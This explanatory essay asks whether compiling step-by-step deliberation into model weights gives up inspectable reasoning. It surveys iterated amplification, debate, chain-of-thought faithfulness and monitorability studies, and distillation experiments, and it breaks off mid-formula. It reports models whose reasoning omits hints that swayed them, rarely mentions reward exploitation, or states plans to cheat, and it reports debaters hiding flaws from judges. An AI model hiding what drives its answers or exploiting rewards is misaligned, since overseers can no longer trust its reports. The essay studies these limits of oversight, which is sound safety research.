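# Whether compiling deliberation into model weights trades away inspectable reasoning

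## Amplification, distillation and the claim at issue

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI models on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or even judge alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question slowly, by splitting it into smaller questions and giving those to copies of an AI model. In distillation, the researchers train the model to give the same answers directly. The improved model then helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

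The slow procedure leaves a written record that someone can go through line by line, while the fast model leaves only an answer. An obvious complaint is that distillation discards the best feature of amplification. This complaint is hard to assess because it combines several claims about what the record was worth and whether anything can replace it.

### Weights, passes and written steps

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It first converts its input, a piece of text or a list of facts, into lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function, such as setting negative values to zero. The next layer does the same to the result. The last layer produces a score for every symbol, or token, that could come next. One run from the input to the next output token is called a single pass. Training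 adjusts the weights slightly, example after example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. People don't choose the individual weights or label what each one does.

The network in the 2018 experiments was small, but its reasoning was already impossible to read from its weights. It ran six layers over the facts and three more over the question, then condensed each answer into 512 numbers, which a small decoder turned into symbols. The layer sizes imply roughly 28 million weights. Together, these weights completely determine the model's behaviour, but reading them would reveal almost nothing about why it gave a particular answer, since no single weight need correspond to anything a person would call a step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this the "black box" problem in its *Issue Brief* (2026), meaning that people can see the output but often cannot understand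 the internal process behind it.

Written steps are different because they are in words. Many current language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and each word becomes input to the next pass, so a reader sees some of the same intermediate results that the model works from. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere call this a unique opportunity for safety, but warn that monitoring the chain of thought misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. The computation within each pass is still unreadable, so writing makes only some points in the process readable.

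### The training loop

Iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still identify its parts and can do very small instances of it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person can split this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and can also judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

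Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. Their training runs four processes side by side:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁. X answers it with A₁. H reads the answer and writes Q₂, and so on for a fixed number of rounds k, after which H gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
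2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers. This spares the person a great deal of work.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help. From these runs the researchers keep only the pairs (Q, A).
4. X learns from the pairs. Training adjusts its weights so that, given Q, it outputs A.

So the steps do teach something, but they teach H′, the stand-in for the person. X learns from questions and answers alone.

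One of the paper's toy tasks shows the loop at work. A permutation σ of 64 items is a rule that sends each item to one of the 64, with no two items going to the same place, like a fixed way of shuffling a deck. The task is to say where an item x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). H's method is to halve the number of applications: σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra application when the number is odd. (The main text of the paper allows up to 64 applications and the appendix stops at 63. The halving rule is the same either way.)

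As a checkable example, suppose σ moves item 5 through a cycle of eleven items: 5 → 12 → 60 → 3 → 28 → 9 → 44 → 31 → 50 → 17 → 41 → 5. To find where item 5 is after 64 applications of σ, H asks for the result of 32 applications, then for the result of 32 more from there.

| Entry | Content | Supplied by | In X's training pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Where does 5 go after 64 applications? | the task | yes |
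| Q₁ | Where does 5 go after 32? | H | no |
| A₁ | 41 | X | no |
| Q₂ | Where does 41 go after 32? | H | no |
| A₂ | 17 | X | no |
| A | 17 | H | yes |

X receives the permutation as a list of facts, plus the first and last rows of the table. It is also trained separately on the question about 32 applications, because the researchers chose the training questions to include subquestions. But no training pair shows that one question is a step towards the other.

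At the start X answers at random. H can look up single applications of σ directly, so it can work out two or three applications without any help, and X learns to copy those answers. With that X as a helper, H can manage four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on up. By the time H asks about 64, X answers questions about 32 in one go. Nobody ever writes out all 64 applications, since each transcript holds just one level of splitting. (In these experiments H was a short hand-coded program and not a person, which matters for how much they can show about human reasoning.)

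AlphaZero, a system for chess, Go and shogi, had already combined slow search with fast imitation by training a network on the results of a slow search through possible moves. In those games the rules determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such external check, and Christiano and colleagues stress that the standard for a good answer is only implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the results. Discarding the intermediate steps is therefore a greater loss than it would be in Go, where the rules determine whether the network won regardless of how it chose its moves.

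What happens to X is an example of compiling, which means training a model on the answers of a multi-step process so that it gives them without writing the steps. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025) analyses a version for language models, in which training "amortizes" the heavy computation otherwise needed at answering time. The computation is done once, in training, so that good answers take little computation later. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained a model on its own answers together with the reasoning that led to them. This was not compiling, because the model learned to produce the written steps as well.

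### What "inspectable" means

Reasoning is inspectable if a person can read it, it is faithful to the computation that produced the answer, and there is little enough of it to check. A record of reasoning can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

Readability is the easiest to test. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the text. The model separately grades coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same output. A trace can get full marks on both and still misreport how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could write the clear, complete and correct steps "5, then 41, then 17" after finding 17 by some other route.

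Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation behind the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set two conditions for a single step to be faithful: the network must encode the step's content internally, and that encoding must help cause the output. Emmons and colleagues hold that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a network's internal computation as reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, ask only that a trace name the key factors, because a trace that reported every influence would amount to a transcript of the entire pass. Models miss even that standard. On a hard medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct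 answers that the model could not have reached without writing out its reasoning, and the traces almost never mentioned it.

The size condition exists because a reader's time is limited. A reader can check two subquestions in seconds, but no one will read a tree of a million, even though every line of it is readable.

Faithfulness is a relation between the trace and the computation. People often confuse it with monitorability, which Bürger and colleagues, following Guan and colleagues, define as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor has to rely on what is visible. The property might be whether the model cheated on a coding task, or whether a hint swayed it, so monitorability depends on who is watching and what they are looking for.

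Li and colleagues give an example of each direction of the gap. In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B examined code for security holes. When the researchers suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is borderline evidence (p = 0.051) that the stated step affected the verdict. Yet a jury of three language models, which was given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always guessing the most common grade.

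In the second case, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint from an authority had changed, while seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism inside the network failed. This is the weaker half of the argument because a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the trace may have contributed nothing.

A compiled model that writes no steps has no trace to be faithful or unfaithful, but observers can still check its answers or look for warning signs in its activations. A developer who gives up inspectable reasoning therefore still has some oversight, though catching a compiled model's bad behaviour doesn't prove that its reasoning is inspectable.

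### Wei Dai's question and the argument

Wei Dai raised this worry with Christiano in 2018, soon after the method was proposed, in the discussion under Dai's essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (corrigibility is, roughly, being helpful while keeping the user in control). Christiano had described amplification as a possible way to learn a "comprehensible" model of the world, and Dai did not see how the model would stay comprehensible after distillation. Christiano replied that the system would represent its knowledge as big trees of messages, and that the trained network would work on compressed versions of these, which an overseer could unpack.

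Dai then distinguished the data a network handles from the network itself. For a translation task with no external database, Dai asked whether distilling the most amplified agent would just produce a model "as opaque as one that's trained directly on some corpus of sentence pairs".

The question compares the compiled model with an ordinary trained model rather than with the slow written procedure. If the answer is yes, compiling has lost something relative to that procedure but nothing relative to ordinary machine learning. How bad that seems depends on which of the two a developer would otherwise have used. The 2018 experiments trained networks both ways on the same tasks, but the published results compare their accuracy and how much training they needed, not their internal computation.

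The complaint about compiling takes the slow process as its baseline. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The slow process is inspectable.
2. The compiled model neither exposes that process nor need follow it.
3. Nothing else gives back what is hidden.

Therefore compiling trades away inspectable reasoning.

The case for the first premise is that a person does the splitting and combining, and every message is text. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a 2019 overview written with comments from Christiano, describes the hope that people can understand and approve of how the process breaks tasks down because it starts from human reasoning. Some faithfulness also seems to follow from the setup. In the permutation example, H has only 41 and 17 to work from, so the result does depend on the written subanswers. But X produced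 41 in an unreadable pass, and in the runs that supply X's training pairs, another network, H′, always does the splitting. If the slow process is less inspectable than it looks, compiling it loses less inspectability.

Christiano and colleagues grant the second premise. They describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expect that the procedure X learns will generally not mirror it. They count this as a strength, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. Item 5 shows how the learned procedure could differ. Its loop has eleven items and 64 = 5 × 11 + 9, so a network could skip the five full circuits and count nine places on from 5 to reach 17. A network that halves would give the same answer, and training on the pair would reward both equally. This shows only that a network need not follow the decomposition,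 and what trained networks actually do is a matter for experiment.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A developer might train the model on reasoning steps as well as answers, read the reasoning out of the model's activations, or rerun the slow process on the same question and compare the results. Christiano's agenda relied on what the 2019 overview calls informed oversight, in which the amplified system is stronger than the model it trains and finds out what that model is doing and why. In a comment on the overview, Christiano says that an unaided person will not be able to understand the AI at all, so the overseer has to be a team of people and AI systems. This standard is looser than "readable by a person", and someone who accepts it may reject the third premise on the same evidence that convinces someone with the stricter standard that the premise is true.

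The word "trades" also implies that the developer could have kept the slow process. That was never possible for the idealised version, in which a person consults copies who consult further copies without limit. According to the overview, the reason for distilling is that the full tree takes more computation than anyone could ever supply.

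## How inspectable the slow process is

The permutation example is small enough to write out in full. The question of where item 5 goes after 64 applications splits into two questions about 32 applications, then four about 16, and so on down to 64 questions about a single application, which H can look up. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 questions. At thirty seconds each, a person could read them all in about an hour.

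If every question splits into b subquestions and the splitting continues for d levels, the bottom level has bᵈ questions and the whole tree has

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

The permutation tree has b = 2 and d = 6, but other tasks have a larger b. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, answering one question with help took three to ten calls to X, so three and ten are reasonable values of b to try.

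| Subquestions per question (b) | Levels (d) | Questions in all | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 127 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 6 | 1,093 | 9 hours |
| 3 | 10 | 88,573 | 18 working weeks |
| 10 | 6 | 1,111,111 | 4.6 working years |
| 10 | 10 | 11,111,111,111 | 46,000 working years |

Hiring more readers barely helps. With ten subquestions per question, a team ten times as large can read one more level.

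Realistic questions quickly produce large trees of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues outline how a person might decide which of two public transit designs is better, and their outline already has 26 subquestions on three levels. It leaves the branch on risks unexpanded, and some entries, such as the one on the most important considerations for each route or group of users, stand for dozens of questions. The premise therefore fails on size for any tree worth building, unless a reader can learn enough from a small part of it.

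### What spot checks establish

Checking one node means reading a question, its subquestions and their answers, and deciding whether the answer to the question follows from the subanswers. If it follows at every node, and every lookup is right, the answer at the top is right. A single passed check shows only that the node's answer is right if its subanswers are.

Suppose one lookup sends item 9 to 31 instead of 44. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so later steps can't cancel the error. The final answer is wrong even though the other 126 nodes all pass. A reader who checks one node at random has a 1 in 127 chance of finding the fault, and checking more nodes at random raises that chance only in proportion to the number checked.

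Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they encountered this problem with debate, a related method in which two debaters defend opposite answers and a judge examines part of the argument. With people as the debaters, the dishonest one could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and also none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Anyone who tests small pieces of either claim will almost always find them correct.

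Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since a judge could see that factoring is the harder problem. But they found the same pattern in arguments about physics questions, where it was much less obvious. They conclude that a reader can trust a tree only if it is small enough for a search to find a flaw, or robust enough that overturning it takes many flaws. They also think this may be an important limit on iterated amplification. The parallel is inexact because a dishonest debater hides the flaw on purpose, while a careless model probably makes the same kind of mistake in many places, which a modest sample would catch.

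Some errors appear only when answers are combined. In the transit example, disruption during building work could be included in both non-financial costs and construction costs. Each estimate might be accurate when checked separately, but the total would count the disruption twice. Someone who checks the node that adds them up might notice, but only if each subanswer includes a description of what it covers as well as a figure. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in debates, where a debater could make several true claims that were misleading in combination. They addressed it by letting the opponent challenge the combination itself. In a slow process, a reader can similarly check the nodes where answers are combined as well as the ones at the bottom.

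Small doubts also add up. If a conclusion depends on 64 independent claims all being true, and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 53% likely (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53), even though each claim would look safe on its own. In the physics trees, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think that is probably unreasonable to expect.

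All this assumes that the checker can recognise a bad step when it sees one. Li and colleagues tested a jury of language models on security analyses written by three models. The jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even though it had the reference answer. One analysis it passed rested entirely on a misunderstanding of where a text string ends in the C programming language. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same material, so better checkers exist, but they are slow and expensive.

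### Only one level is visible

A more basic objection to the premise is that nobody writes out the whole tree. The stored transcript for item 5 contains three of the 127 questions, and X supplies both subanswers without writing any steps. The whole computation is visible only at the start of training, when H works from lookups alone. From the second round on, the readable transcript depends on opaque answers from X. X learned to give those answers from earlier transcripts, most of which also depended on opaque answers.

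The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that each round of training imitates a tree one level deeper. Only the top level is readable, so as the tree deepens, the readable part becomes a smaller fraction of the reasoning behind the answer.

In the 2018 experiments, even identifying which model produced a subanswer would have been awkward, because X changed continuously during training and the subanswers came from a running average of its weights over about 1,000 batches of examples. A developer who wanted to query the model that produced the 41 would need to have saved that average.

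Christiano and colleagues also measured how errors travel up the levels. The amplified system was always slightly less accurate at one level than X was at the level below, because it needs several correct subanswers to get one answer right. X in turn was less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. A transcript can therefore end in a wrong answer even if everything it shows is correct.

Any subanswer can be expanded on demand. A reader who doubts the 41 can ask the amplified system where item 5 goes after 32 applications and get a transcript with two questions about 16 applications. The reader can then expand one of those, and so on. After six expansions, counting the original transcript as the first, the reader reaches a lookup, having read 13 questions instead of 127. The accuracy measurements support checking answers this way, because each expansion replaces a hard question with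 easier ones that X answers more reliably. If X made a mistake in learning to answer questions about 32 applications directly, the expansion has a good chance of exposing it.

The reply has limits, though. An expansion gives one derivation of 41, but X may have reached it another way, so expanding tests the answer without revealing how X got it. The expansion also has to stop somewhere. In the permutation task, it can stop at H's lookups, which always return the truth. A question such as how often a transit system will be out of service doesn't reduce to facts like that, so at some point the reader has to accept somebody's judgement. Finally, following one path leaves 114 questions unread. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show a whole tree was sound by going through well-chosen parts of it, but after their experiments they called this overly optimistic.

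A weaker version of the first premise still holds, and it has some value. Any given part of the slow process can be made readable if someone requests it and runs the necessary computation. But the complaint about compiling is that a developer gives up something stronger, a readable record of how the system reached its answer.

### Whether models report what influenced them

For current language models, the slow process is often a single long chain of thought rather than a tree of messages. This removes the problem of unseen levels but makes faithfulness harder to judge, because one model writes every step and can be influenced by things it never mentions.

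Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Rewarding models for correct final answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

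Those models were from early 2025. Young repeated the design on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to this rate, but the kind of hint mattered a lot. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had picked the option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

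The exact percentages are unreliable. Young used two automatic methods to decide what counted as acknowledgement, and for Qwen3.5-27B one gave 68.3% and the other 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were blunter. But no model reached 100% by either method, so a reader can't rule out an influence just because the trace doesn't mention it.

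Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Training a compiled model on the answers alone would lose most of these references, and all of them for GPT-OSS-120B.

Splitting questions up does seem to make a model's reasoning more faithful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of getting one Claude model to reason through 1,200 multiple-choice questions, at a time when chains of thought came from prompting and not from special training. One method was an ordinary chain of thought. Another, factored decomposition, is close to amplification: the model writes subquestions and answers each in a fresh context. To decide whether the band The Shins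 formed before Paramore, it writes a separate subquestion about when each band formed, and the copy answering about The Shins isn't shown the original question or any bias in it.

The researchers then planted a mistake in one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed for 9.6% of questions with a chain of thought and for 33.6% with factored decomposition, which suggests that the model relied more on the decomposed steps. Some of the gap may instead come from cases where the model corrected the mistake in the next line, which would also leave the answer unchanged. In a second test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with a chain of thought and by 9.2 with factored decomposition. Without any interference, factored decomposition was less accurate, at 81.8% compared with 86.0% for the chain of thought.

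This is the best experimental support for the first premise, but it comes from a single old model on fairly easy questions. It also concerns only how the answer depends on the written subanswers. When a copy answers "1996", we still can't read how it arrived at that year.

### Text that carries the computation

A model's written reasoning may be part of its computation, if the model writes a step and then uses it, as a person uses a number jotted down in the middle of a sum. The text may instead be a rationalisation, which only gives reasons for an answer the model had already reached. Bürger and colleagues take this distinction from Emmons and others, who argued that monitoring had failed in earlier experiments because the models there didn't need their written reasoning.

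One way to tell the two apart is to interrupt the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models at various points and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the network's internal activity, and asked another language model to identify the answer from the text so far. On MMLU, a test that mostly asks for recall, the forced answers and the probes revealed the final answer almost from the start, long before the model reading the text could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together for DeepSeek-R1. The contrast between the two tests was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. Stopping the models once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar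 accuracy.

A model sometimes makes a decision before it writes any text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written a word of reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal activity in the opposite direction, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasons for the new choice.

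Both kinds of text can appear in the same trace. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each step by slightly changing its numbers and measuring how much the model's confidence in its eventual answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps also altered, then average the sizes of the two effects. If changing a step lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the effects are 0.02 and 0.20, so the step scores 0.11. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by the model Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps, which Zhao and colleagues call decorative, were passages in which the model appeared to be double-checking its work.

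The score probably undercounts useful steps. It is based on the answer the model gives right after a step, so a remark such as "try small cases first" would score near zero even if every useful later step came from it. But when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, accuracy mostly held, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly ruined it. They then trained a smaller model on 300 traces with the low-scoring half removed. Its reasoning on the mathematics problems shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

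Compiling deliberation into weights loses inspectable reasoning only when the written deliberation helps produce the answer. If the answer is already determined before a model writes 800 words of deliberation, the computation that produced it was never readable, and training another model to answer directly removes only the words. If the answer instead emerges as the text accumulates, the compiled model has to do internally what the slow process did on the page, and readers can no longer see steps that contributed to the answer. This second case is most common on hard questions, where a model can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps.

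Rationalising text is still useful. It lets a reader judge whether the argument is good, though a developer can also ask for an argument after compiling. It can also reveal that a model plans to cheat, and this use is harder to replace because a compiled model that writes nothing gives no such warning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that models sometimes state such a plan explicitly ("Let's hack") on tasks where they may not need to think in writing.

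Even when the written reasoning carries the computation, it doesn't always show what drives it. Bürger and colleagues studied the small model Qwen3-8B, whose diagnoses of thyroid disease depended on the patient's sex although its reasoning almost never mentioned it. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the sex and kept it fixed up to the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the sex to the case description and asked for an immediate answer. The diagnosis moved only about 7% as much as when the model knew the sex from the beginning, so most of the influence must have come from changes in what the model wrote in its reasoning. Compiling that reasoning into the weights would lose steps that produced the diagnosis, but someone who read every step would still not have known that the patient's sex mattered.

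## What distillation keeps and what it discards

The second premise of the complaint about compiling is that a compiled model doesn't show the slow process and need not follow it internally. Developers have some control over what the model shows, because they choose what it has to imitate. They have much less control over what happens inside the network, because the usual training signal contains almost no information about it.

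### What the training loss leaves open

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. When X learns from N pairs of questions and answers, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(A | Q),

where θ stands for all the weights, the sum runs over the N pairs, and P_θ(A | Q) is the probability that the network gives to answer A after reading question Q. For item 5 and 64 applications, the answer is 17. If X gives 17 a probability of 0.9, this pair adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 to the sum. At a probability of 0.99 it adds only 0.010. Whatever happens inside the network affects the loss only through this one probability.

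A network could also reach 17 without halving the problem or counting nine places around item 5's loop of eleven. It could count two places back, because 66 applications make six circuits and 64 is two short of that. It might also work out the results of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 applications for every item before it receives a question, since the 2018 network processes all the facts about a permutation first and reuses that work for many questions. If all these procedures gave 17 a probability of 0.99, they would have the same loss on this pair.

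Adding training questions rules out some alternatives. Christiano and colleagues drew each permutation at random from about 10⁸⁹ possibilities and tested X on examples held back from training, so a memorised list of answers would have failed. But the four procedures above are correct for every permutation, so no question can distinguish them by their answers. Telling them apart would require looking inside the network or finding a revealing pattern in its mistakes.

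Realistic tasks allow a worse outcome, in which the model learns a wrong procedure that nearly always agrees with the slow process. For example, a model trained on careful comparisons of transit designs might learn to prefer whichever design costs less. If the cheaper design won 95% of the comparisons, this shortcut would have a fairly low loss, but the model would give bad advice in the cases where careful comparison matters.

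Neural networks take such shortcuts. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues trained student networks to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which gives a student more information than the answer alone. Their images had up to three cues to the right category: a photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing, and the position of a patch of random pixels. When both networks' training images included the patch, teacher and student learned its position and ignored the pictures. A student could also learn to use the clothing, a cue its teacher had never learned, when the clothing matched the patch in the student's own training images.

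Wu and colleagues studied small image classifiers and measured which parts of an image they relied on, not the steps they took. Two networks can rely on the same cues and still process them differently, so copying a teacher's cues is easier than copying its whole procedure. Matching the teacher's outputs was not enough to copy even the cues. Two other training methods, which compared more than the outputs, often brought the student closer to its teacher but still didn't transfer everything.

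### The 2018 experiments

For each of their five toy tasks, Christiano and colleagues counted how often training had to call H, the hand-coded program that splits questions.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions that refer to each other? | 6,000 |
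| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t in a network of one-way links? | 24,000 |

Networks that learned the same tasks from correct answers needed tens of millions of them. With amplification, X reached similar accuracy after modestly more training steps. X also trained on a great many answers, but H′ and X generated them. Each answer took several calls to both models, but X trained on it about ten times, so generating the data took about as much computation as learning from it. Amplification therefore needed roughly twice the computation per question.

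The small number of calls to H shows that splitting questions was much easier to learn than answering them. X loses the decomposition that Christiano and colleagues call "discarded as an artifact of training", but the whole system can retain it if a developer also keeps H′.

In the shortest-path task, even the slow process never contained a complete derivation, unlike in the permutation task, where compiling hides one that someone could write out in full. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the amplified system queries X with that same question. It then gets a second candidate, which is either another answer from X or a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, it keeps the one that X rates as closer to y. Anyone can follow this transcript, but its first subquestion is the original question, so no finite tree of subquestions ever justified X's answers. They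 got better during training as good candidates replaced bad ones.

### Compiling prompts and scratchpads

With language models, the slow process and the compiled model can start out as the same network. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced a simple version called context distillation. The researchers had a prompt made up of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they wanted a model to behave as if it had just read the prompt. They trained it with the loss

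L(θ) = KL( p₀(y | C) ‖ p_θ(y) ),

where C is the prompt, y is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match.

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had just read the prompt, which differs from training it on the prompt itself. For example, a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list learns that such lists are common but doesn't predict 64 without the preceding numbers. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, though people who chatted with both preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

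Distilling a prompt into a model's weights loses little inspectable reasoning. The developer still has the text, which describes how the model should behave, and reading the prompt never showed how the model used it.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to written reasoning. Their model first solves a problem x using detailed instructions and a scratchpad for intermediate steps, producing an output y. A simple function f then removes the reasoning from y and keeps only the final answer. The researchers train the same model to produce f(y) from x with only a minimal prompt.

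A small model first learned from 500 worked examples to use a scratchpad for additions of up to eight digits. It then got 93% right with the scratchpad and none without it. After distillation, it got about 95% right without writing any steps. A larger model that learned to add this way also improved on simple word problems, from 17% to 30%, so the skill had some use beyond the format it had practised.

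Snell and colleagues compare this with learning to type a friend's phone number. At first you recall each digit and look for the key, but after enough repetitions you type it without conscious thought. The psychologist John Anderson calls this kind of change "knowledge compilation" in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982). Practice merges several small steps into one and builds remembered facts into the skill itself, so the person no longer has to recall them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud can report only what passes through short-term memory. Once a step is automatic, its intermediate results no longer appear there, so the person can't report them and may offer a plausible guess when asked.

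The comparison is useful but limited. Someone who types a number automatically once went through the steps, whereas X is never given any steps. Developers can also save a copy of the model before compiling it, which no one can do with a person's mind.

A 2024 experiment applied the idea to four slower ways of using one large model, Llama-2-70B-chat. The researchers ran each slow method on questions without known answers and threw away the intermediate text. For most tasks they sampled several answers and kept the most common one. When the task was to judge which of two responses was better, they kept a verdict only if it stayed the same after they swapped the order of the responses. They then trained the model to give the answers they had kept directly, without the intermediate text.

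| Slow method | Task | Direct | Slow | Compiled | Tokens written, slow → compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Join the last letters of some words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Remove opinions from the question, then answer | Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
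| Score two responses on several criteria, then combine | Agree with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Chain of thought | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The last-letters result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the compiled model runs a hidden copy of the slow method, because the compiled model was almost always right while the slow method was right less than half the time. Voting explains part of the gap, since it removed many wrong answers from the training data, but the compiled model still reached 87.5% accuracy without that filter. Training the model on its own filtered direct answers, without using the slow method, also raised its accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from practising the task, and perhaps from learning the expected answer format.

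The judging task is the clearest example of what a reader loses. The slow method lists criteria such as relevance and accuracy, scores both responses on each, and combines the scores, so a reader can object that it gave tone too much weight. The compiled model writes only a four-token verdict. It agrees with people more often, but a reader can't tell from its output which criteria it applied, or whether it applied any.

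Compiling failed completely on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The data may be one reason, since the researchers had only 7,461 training pairs and about 43% of the answers were wrong. Other researchers have trained much smaller models on about 378,000 GSM8K-style examples that gave only the answers, and got up to 38% right, so the failure doesn't prove that a model can't learn to solve such problems without writing steps. Still, a developer who used this recipe for mathematics would have had to keep the chain of thought.

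### Removing the steps gradually

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used the 38% as the baseline for stepwise internalisation. This method starts with a model that writes out all its steps and removes them a few tokens at a time.

The written steps for 12 × 34 are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes each number with its digits reversed to make carrying easier, so its full output is "8 4 + 0 6 3" followed by "8 0 4". The next training stage removes the first 8, and the model has to start from "4 + 0 6 3". After six stages, only the answer remains.

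If z₁, …, zₘ are the tokens of the written steps, y is the answer, x is the problem and s is the number of tokens already removed, the loss for one example is

−log P_θ(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

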